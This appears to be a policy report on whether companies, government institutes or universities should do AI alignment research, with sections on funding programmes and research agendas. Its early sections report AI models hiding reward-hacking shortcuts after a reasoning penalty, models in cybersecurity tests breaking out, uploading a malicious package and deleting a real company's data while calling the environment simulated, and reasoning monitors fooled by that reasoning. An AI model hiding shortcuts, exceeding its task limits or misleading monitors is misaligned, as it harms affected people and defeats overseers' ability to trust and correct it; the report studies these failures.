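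*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

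According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with hacking, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent.

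Google also examined a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty likely caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A university could run this experiment on purpose with an open-weight model, so the finding about penalties did not strictly require a company. But only insiders could report that such accidents happen at leading developers. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and it traced the problem to several configuration errors.

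### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

Anthropic's assessment of the 2026 break-ins is the fullest example of a company studying its own failures. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It later found a fourth and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. The wider search found no other case as serious.

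The investigators then tried to find out why the models had continued. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had called their surroundings a simulation, and Anthropic had largely believed them. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, at least as a full account.

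The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package, each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. It was evidently able to understand the evidence, but interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan.

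The team also replayed the incident from chosen points, changing what the model saw. Adding stronger hints that the internet was real just before the model settled on its plan raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before. When a message stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

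A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier. Anthropic concluded from results like these that the model was reckless and its reasoning biased. The company's tools for reading the model's internal state gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal representations.

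The company also built simulated tasks to see whether newer models would do the same:

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did better, but these percentages are poor estimates of behaviour in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

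Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, but it found that adding more training tasks aimed at alignment reduced the problem.

The search through 481 million transcripts and the study of the training data required an insider. A public laboratory with suitable access to the model could repeat much of the replay work, because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on the analysis. The argument from closeness to training is therefore stronger for questions about where a behaviour came from than for questions about what a model does in a given situation.

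### The company as judge in its own case

A company that investigates itself decides which failures to examine, how hard to look and how serious they are. Anthropic rated each incident on a scale from green to red and called the ratings subjective. It also relied heavily on language models to classify millions of transcripts. That was reasonable, since nobody could read them all, but language models can be misled by the text they review. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

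Outside pressure also helped bring these failures to light. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found the fourth break-in, which had sat unnoticed in its records since January. A company can learn from the records it owns, but it may need outside prompting to examine them.

Commercial pressure could also crowd out alignment research. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company responded with the freeze and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it could have chosen not to. Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's public safety roadmap contained no goal for alignment. The company does alignment research anyway,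 but without a stated goal outsiders have fewer commitments to hold it to.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper on monitoring such reasoning. Shorter reasoning is cheaper to run and faster for customers, so a developer may have commercial grounds to accept it even if it makes oversight harder. That motive is plausible, but the reported change in Astra does not prove that OpenAI acted on it.

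The dispute over motives became public in November 2026, when signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement before the company's planned public share sale. The signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that they also included people who want AI to develop faster.

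In August, Anthropic wrote that it was putting safety ahead of speed inside the company, and that the world would benefit if the whole industry adopted a verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. The statement is a judgement on the company's conduct and contains no evidence about the quality of its alignment research. It still matters when deciding who should do the research, because a company's findings are less useful if much of its audience distrusts the motive behind them.

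### System cards, outside evaluators and liability

Companies can answer that they publish what they find. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and test results, released with the model. Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also has one. These documents give outsiders specific claims to check.

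System cards are less reliable as warnings, because they can only cover situations that somebody thought to test. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier cards. Claude Fable 5, for example, had talked itself into fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical. Yet Anthropic's testing before release did not show how badly Mythos 5 would behave. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests.

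Companies also invite outsiders to check their work, and some are beginning to let evaluators work inside the company. The value of such a check depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

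METR had much more information for its November study of a different section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Letting an evaluator publish a disagreement like this helps answer the charge that companies judge themselves. For the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to let METR interview staff, who may share confidential information, and see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

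Liability also gives a company a financial reason to find its models' failures before customers or strangers do, if it must pay for the damage they cause. This works best when someone can identify the damage and trace it to a model. For example, in one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records, and that company would know what it had lost and whom to blame.

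Google's accidental penalty injured nobody, and any later harm from a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts would be hard to trace to one faulty training run. Liability can also discourage companies from investigating, because an internal report on a dangerous tendency may become evidence that the company knew about it. So liability probably encourages work on visible accidents more than work on the hidden tendencies that interest alignment researchers most.

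If governments leave the research to companies and only set standards, the companies will still have an interest in what those standards require. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) described both firms as warning about the technology while seeking to shape the controls on it. Officials who accepted Anthropic's first explanation of the break-ins might have written rules about network settings and learned only weeks later that the models' reasoning was also at fault.

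## The case for paying universities and independent institutes to do it

A government can pay for alignment research without employing the researchers. Most states already fund part of their medical and physics research through grants to universities, where professors decide how to do the work. Supporters of this arrangement for alignment accept that companies will leave some valuable research undone, but they doubt that a ministry is the best place to do it. They think the state should provide money, computing power and expert review, and leave the science to others.

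OpenAI accepts part of this case in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, writing that companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no comparative advantage in many other useful kinds of inquiry. Irving reached a similar conclusion at AISI. When he left Google DeepMind, he assumed most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company. He calls this "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*, although he still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to a frontier model's internals.

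### What outsiders can offer

A tenured university professor can publish a result that embarrasses a minister or a company and keep the job. Independent institutes rarely offer tenure, but they have no product to sell and no policy to defend. Resolution, an alignment institute that Irving co-founded in 2026, expects that it may find only obstacles to alignment, in which case "it is easier to be loud from the outside".

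Tenure protects researchers less than it seems to. The doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who do much of the work don't have it, and a professor who offends a funder will keep their salary but may lose the money that pays for students and computers.

Grants can also pay for many different ideas at once. If each of 60 projects has a 2% chance of an important advance, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. But if all 60 teams rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models learn, they will all fail. OpenAI therefore wants outsiders to do "uncorrelated" work, which would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working on stronger models.

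Theory is the most promising field for outsiders because it depends more on time than on proprietary information. A mathematician can study whether debate between two AI systems favours the honest one by working from a definition of the game, without the weights of any commercial model. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, argues in a statement published by the UK AI Security Institute that provable guarantees suit alignment because a solution must withstand "optimization pressure". Training rewards whatever scores well, so it tends to exploit the gaps that a finite set of tests leaves, whereas a proof leaves no such gaps as long as its assumptions hold.

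### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, AISI opened the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, with just over £15 million. That was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year.

Total funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The money came from public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and from several philanthropic and investment funds, including Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

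AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty won grants, or roughly one in thirteen.

*The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes grants of £50,000 to £1 million. An equal split of the fund would give each project about £450,000. Recipients can also get credits for cloud computing and commercial models, and can discuss their ideas with an AISI researcher. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two problems for applicants: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

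The winning projects draw on fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether it works at a useful scale and can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

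The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on the rules and incentives around AI systems. One subject is memory. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers and forgets, which no employer can do with staff, and this may offer new ways to shape the system's behaviour.

LawZero, a Canadian non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won a grant for its "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden goals. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they make careful review more important.

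None of the three projects depends on a company's secrets, which supports the argument for funding outsiders. It is too early to judge the programme by its findings because AISI announced the grants only in February 2026.

Some of the money comes from companies whose models the researchers may criticise. OpenAI states that it had no influence on the selection, and that its gift paid for more of the proposals experts had already vetted. That is a good safeguard for one round, but it would be weaker in the next, because a fund hoping for another £5.6 million has a reason to avoid subjects the donor dislikes.

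In February, AISI promised that applications for another round would open in the summer. According to the project's website, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, although AISI expects to run other academic grants.

### Canada's two streams and one large bet

Canada's national institute divides its research into two streams, one for researchers' questions and one for the government's. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the institute started with C$50 million over five years. In the first stream, researchers propose projects and the charity CIFAR funds them. In the second, the National Research Council, a federal research agency, carries out projects that serve government priorities such as cybersecurity, or involve other countries' institutes.

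CIFAR received C$27 million, more than half of the total, as Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports. It has announced four sets of grants:

| Announced | Projects | Money | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 each | Various, including disinformation campaigns |
| November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 each | Bias against dialects; AI-generated evidence in court |
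| February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 each for one year | Alignment, as part of the Alignment Project |
| March 2026 | 8 | Over C$1 million in all | Social and political effects of AI |

CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, all of it to its first ten grants and two networks, which is a slow start for a C$27 million programme. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) reports the size of the grants, and Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* reports the funding for the networks.

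Most of the projects are not alignment research in the sense used here, partly by design. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that the programme would begin with known and emerging risks and address the longer-term threat to human survival later. A government that pays outsiders for "AI safety" may therefore get good research that is not about alignment.

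The four grants of February 2026 are the clearest exception. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes a project by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta on failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing. AISI's sabotage evaluations ran into the same problem. Jiang plans to apply statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events. Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether corrective training reliably removes a model's bad behaviour or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards.

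A few of the March projects also touch on alignment. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes one by two economists and a computer scientist who want communities to steer a model's behaviour by voting. They are considering quadratic voting, which lets people show how strongly they hold a preference as well as which option they prefer.

In June 2026 a new federal strategy pledged C$50 million for the institute (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). This matches the original budget and may not all be new money. Three months later Canada promised three times as much, C$150 million, to a single organisation, LawZero, and Germany added €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). LawZero (2026) put the joint total at "up to" C$300 million.

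Canada promised LawZero, a single institute, more than five times what it had given CIFAR for the whole field. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will pay for researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero wants Scientist AI to monitor and restrain other AI systems, which takes far more computing power than a typical university project. But giving this much to one institute funds a less varied range of research than many small grants would.

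LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from "market and government pressures". Two governments are now among its major funders, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way to strengthen the country's own AI capacity. LawZero may well keep control of its research, but it will have a harder time ignoring what those governments want.

### Programmes that began and changed course

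The United States funded related university research before Britain did. In 2023 the National Science Foundation joined Open Philanthropy in a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The foundation announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million that autumn, and a second round of applications closed in January 2024.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, took a bolder approach with its Safeguarded AI programme. It wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models and proofs to check another system's actions before they took effect. Part of the programme was to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper needed.

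ARIA cancelled the second phase of that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders expected that they would choose no team. They now thought that ordinary frontier models would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

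ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools for mathematical assurance. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now applies those tools to cybersecurity, and David Dalrymple, who launched it, has become a technical adviser.

If ARIA's forecast was right, the decision saved public money. A funder that has not yet signed contracts can drop an idea more easily than an institute that has hired people to work on it. But the teams that were preparing applications lost some of their work. The episode also weakens the claim that public grants support long-term research, because a theorist who needs ten years cannot rely on a funder that may change its plans after two.

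### Resolution and the departures from AISI

In June 2026 some of the people who had run the Alignment Project left government to do the research themselves. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of AISI's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a small organisation working on alignment theory, to form a non-profit called Sequent. They renamed it Resolution two weeks after the launch because a company founded a month earlier was already called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

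Besides Irving, the founding team included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a tenured post to lead research at Timaeus. More researchers from AISI's alignment team followed. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, left in August, but he returned to a previous post at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Henry de Zoete, who had helped establish AISI, became its director.

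Resolution's founders believe the companies' experiments are unlikely to give good grounds for confidence before someone trains a superintelligent system. A model may behave well in training and tests, but developers need a reason to expect the same behaviour on long tasks in the real world. The founders want to find such reasons by combining theory with experiments. They think any of their ideas could fail, so they plan to pursue many at once.

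Two of these ideas might complement each other, with progress on either making the other more useful. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn and generalise. This work might reveal when in training an intervention has the most effect, but it cannot determine which behaviour to encourage. Scalable oversight might determine that, but it could fail if models learn bad shortcuts that nobody understands.

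The founders also want to prove asymptotic guarantees, which AISI's alignment team had pursued. They do not expect to prove them for real neural networks, so they will prove what follows from simplifying assumptions about training, then try to make actual training match those assumptions as closely as they can.

In July the institute announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the institute needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift, the grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

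The founders' stated reasons do not support reading the move as a verdict against research inside government. They said they had not joined a company because they might need to raise the alarm and feared being drawn into the same few lines of work as everyone else. Irving gave family reasons for leaving AISI, called it his favourite job so far and planned to stay on as an adviser.

The move suggests that a government institute can lose its theorists easily. Their work needed neither secret intelligence nor official status, so they could take it with them, and a charity could offer them a much larger budget. AISI kept the work that depends more on its position, such as the sabotage evaluations and the inquiry into its own July incident. It also lost people who knew how to choose and guide outside projects, which may be one reason the Alignment Project has no second round this year.

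Resolution's founders also argue against spreading research too thinly. They think ideas from different fields need to mix, and that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, separate groups that share results every six months will have few chances to combine their ideas. They aim to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, in divisions whose directors choose their own research. This could preserve some of the variety of small teams, although all the directors report to Irving.

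### Slow grants, scarce computing power and few donors

Public grants are slow. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from opening to announcing its winners, while Coefficient Giving confirmed $160 million for Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. A private funder that already knows the applicants can skip an open competition, but it will then miss people it has never heard of, such as a physicist with a new idea about optimisers.

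Governments can also move faster than they did in that case. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives a timetable totalling eight to ten weeks from application to decision for a smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their progress. A university can cover salaries in the meantime, but a new institute may struggle to.

Delay should matter less for theory, which takes years anyway, but the field may not have that long. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes a group that will try to create new theory for understanding minds, which will take a great deal of patience. Gillen admits that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and thinks efforts to delay superintelligence generally deserve higher priority.

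Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments. Its founders cite the settling of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures as a sign that models can now help. They also warn that models lack the judgement to choose the right theorem to prove, and that mistakes of judgement are hard to catch.

This plan weakens the claim that theorists can manage without access to the best models. They increasingly need frontier models as assistants, even if they may not need to study the models' internals. Resolution expects companies to hold back some of their strongest models for long periods and to share them only with organisations that have good security. A large institute can afford that security more easily than a professor with two students. The Alignment Project's computing credits help only with models already on sale.

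The independent institutes also depend on very few donors. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and under its earlier name it also helped fund the American university programme. If it changed its priorities, much of the field would suffer at once. Resolution hopes for more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. But the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, and both sources would depend heavily on the companies' success.

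This is a good argument for public money, since government budgets do not rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Public money works best as one source among several, because an institute that gets most of its income from a single ministry is still dependent on one funder.

### Whether AISI should hand out the money

Even people who want the state to pay for outside research disagree about who should manage the grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November 2026 that AISI should not become a research funder. They see its technical staff as its most important asset and want them to concentrate on work nobody else can do.

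AISI already funds research through the Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund, and it has supported another 20 projects on the wider risks that AI poses to society. Whether it should fund more depends partly on the staff time required. For the Alignment Project, AISI assessed more than 800 applications, worked with 101 shortlisted teams and offered the winners continuing advice. The people best able to do this work could otherwise have been testing models.

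OpenAI, by contrast, considers AISI well placed to direct grants on this scale because it has experience running them and has brought governments, companies and charities together. Expertise matters because an ordinary grant officer would struggle to tell a promising proof strategy from a hopeless one. Managing the grants also keeps AISI's staff in touch with research outside government, which makes them better advisers to ministers.

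The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set research priorities and lend its technical teams to large projects run with ARIA, on subjects such as verifying what AI developers have done. The same arrangement could work for alignment. ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, both contributed to the Alignment Project, and either could handle the applications, contracts and payments while a few AISI researchers judged the science. AISI would still have to keep enough alignment researchers to do this, and several have left to work for Resolution.

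## Who chooses the research questions

The winners of Alignment Project grants chose their own methods, but AISI had already picked the two problems they could work on. Most alignment researchers have this sort of partial freedom, and where they work determines who sets their agenda.

In a company, managers decide which projects get staff and computing power, and research that also improves the product has an advantage. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes corporate research teams that have become closely integrated with product teams. Some safety techniques also make a model more capable, so a company may study them and keep the results from its rivals.

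A public laboratory answers to a ministry and often works with security agencies. The AI Security Institute gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially if the most advanced models make them worse. The National Cyber Security Centre helps it decide which cyberattacks to study, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, does the same for crime. Under its mandate, CAISI must coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. These partners know a great deal about hostile states and criminals but have had less reason to study software that pursues the wrong goal on its own. Their advice therefore probably leads a laboratory to study misuse more and alignment less.

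University professors propose their own projects, and funders and other academics decide which ones go ahead. Researchers tend to write for reviewers who share their interests. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found two largely separate communities, one concerned with deceptive models and human extinction and the other with bias and present harms. In the network, 83% of connections were between members of the same community.

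Companies pay for some university work too. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of industry-funded papers at top AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022. The true share is probably higher, because the count relies on acknowledgements and authors sometimes forget to mention a funder.

### What the leading companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, examines which safety topics companies choose. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at one of the three companies. The researchers read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to the topic that fitted best.

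| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 |

Delaney and his co-authors then asked how work on each topic might improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. Companies have good reason to study training on human feedback, because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend. Within that topic, though, they have more reason to refine methods they already use than to develop debate, which may need years of work. Interpretability research is harder to explain by commercial incentives. Anthropic wrote most of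 the interpretability papers, and Delaney and his co-authors suspected that the company's own values and history explained this better than any general incentive.

They expected companies to go on neglecting three topics. The first was model organisms of misalignment, which are simple models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault. A company that builds one may alarm the public, encourage regulation and create evidence that it knew its products could be unsafe. The second was multi-agent safety, the study of harm that AI systems can do when they interact. It may be unclear whose system caused such harm, so each developer has less reason to prevent it. The third was safety by design, the search for kinds of AI that would be safer from the start than today's. This work is too speculative to help with a company's next product.

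The forecast has been only partly right. Anthropic later did model-organism research using its own faulty training environments and published the embarrassing result. But safety by design has relied more heavily on governments, as predicted. Britain's ARIA funded the Safeguarded AI programme, and Canada and Germany are now funding LawZero's Scientist AI.

### Companies and universities compared

Strauss and colleagues gathered a broader set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used a language model to help classify the papers. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they divided the credit in proportion to the number of authors at each, so a company with two of four authors received credit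 for half a paper and half its citations. The figures below use this adjustment.

| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Share of papers on high-risk uses and harms | 4% | 6% |

The companies' safety research concentrated on work before a model's release, mainly testing and alignment. Strauss and colleagues use "alignment" to mean adjusting a model after its initial training. Academics did nearly all the recent work on bias and wrote 53 papers on misinformation, compared with the companies' eight. Together, the two groups produced only 22 papers on behavioural problems including persuasion, sycophancy and reward hacking, and none of those papers dealt with addiction.

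Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harm. A company's records of how people use its models could reveal such harm, but publishing them might invite lawsuits. That risk plausibly explains the companies' 4%, but it explains less about the universities, which reached only 6% with no product to protect. Academics may lack the data, since companies rarely share their records. Whatever the reason, the universities did not have a very different agenda despite their independence from the companies.

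Someone who worries about alignment would also see the gap differently, because most of the neglected subjects concern what people do with AI or what AI does to them, and the companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than the universities did. Delaney and his co-authors looked at similar companies and worried that there was too little research on deceptive models, while Strauss and colleagues thought such research was crowding out more urgent questions. Counting papers can't settle which of them is right, because that depends on which harms one expects.

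### What paper counts miss

Small decisions about method can change these numbers substantially. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found no papers on multi-agent safety, but its rules excluded Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well AI agents cooperate. The citation count for OpenAI omitted a paper on training models to follow instructions, whose citations, about 13,000, would have raised the total by almost three-quarters.

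Paper counts also miss research that companies don't publish. Companies are especially likely to keep research on resisting attacks secret, because publishing a defence may help attackers get round it. And each paper counts once, whether it took two people a month or thirty people a year.

Two newer counts go up to 2025. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched papers from several of the same conferences for keywords and put the 2025 share at about 12%. Much of the difference probably comes from how they define safety. *Whose Safety?* counted only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, while *Brainrot* also included subjects such as hate speech and factual errors.

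Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical documents of seven families of commercial models, and found much the same priorities as in the conference papers. Companies and academics both largely ignored the possibility that people will lose skills or become addicted. Only ten of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025 dealt with these and other threats to users' minds. Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that academics follow industry because it has the money, computers and talent. They also suggest a more innocent reason, that researchers everywhere prefer problems they can easily measure. They acknowledge that these explanations rest heavily on their own impressions.

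None of these studies treats government institutes as a separate group, so the evidence on public agendas has to come mostly from the institutes' mandates, which governments have rewritten several times.

### Britain's turn from safety to security

When the British government launched its institute in November 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control over AI. It narrowed that range when it renamed the institute in February 2025. The institute would now concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change.

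AISI's later research agenda largely supports what he said. It covers crime and cyberattacks, but also AI's wider effects on the economy and society and its use to manipulate or deceive people. The institute therefore kept many of its social questions and dropped some of the most politically contentious ones.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) defines "security" as protecting AI models, data and infrastructure from malicious interference, together with the use of AI in cyber-defence. Alignment would hardly fit that definition. AISI uses the word more broadly, and its agenda includes AI systems that take harmful action "without meaningful human oversight".

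Alignment research at AISI grew after it became the AI Security Institute. Within six months it had opened the Alignment Project, and by November 2025 it had published its first sabotage tests. The researchers who left for Resolution in 2026 did not give the institute's name or remit as a reason. The security label may even have helped alignment research, since a minister can easily explain why the state should study machines that escape control.

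### Two new names in Washington

The first American renaming changed the mandate as well as the name. The US AI Safety Institute's strategic vision of May 2024 covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. A year later, the Trump administration considered renaming the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities.

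The final version, on 3 June 2025, dropped the word "Safety". In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new centre became industry's main government contact for testing. Its tasks included testing for national security risks, comparing American and foreign systems, and helping with voluntary standards. It was also to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, but the list of tasks did not mention individual rights.

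One of the centre's tasks is close to alignment research. It is required to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from adversary countries. Alignment researchers would look for the same problems in every model, including American ones. The mandate does not forbid this broader search, and the centre has studied cheating by AI agents, but its staff have not been told to make the search a priority.

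Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the renaming marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The list of tasks supports this view, although the centre continued to test for cyber and biological risks.

The second renaming changed almost nothing except the vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI. In a poll Trump had posted on social media, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior". NIST's current list of CAISSI's tasks is nearly word for word the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion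 among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still using the old term.

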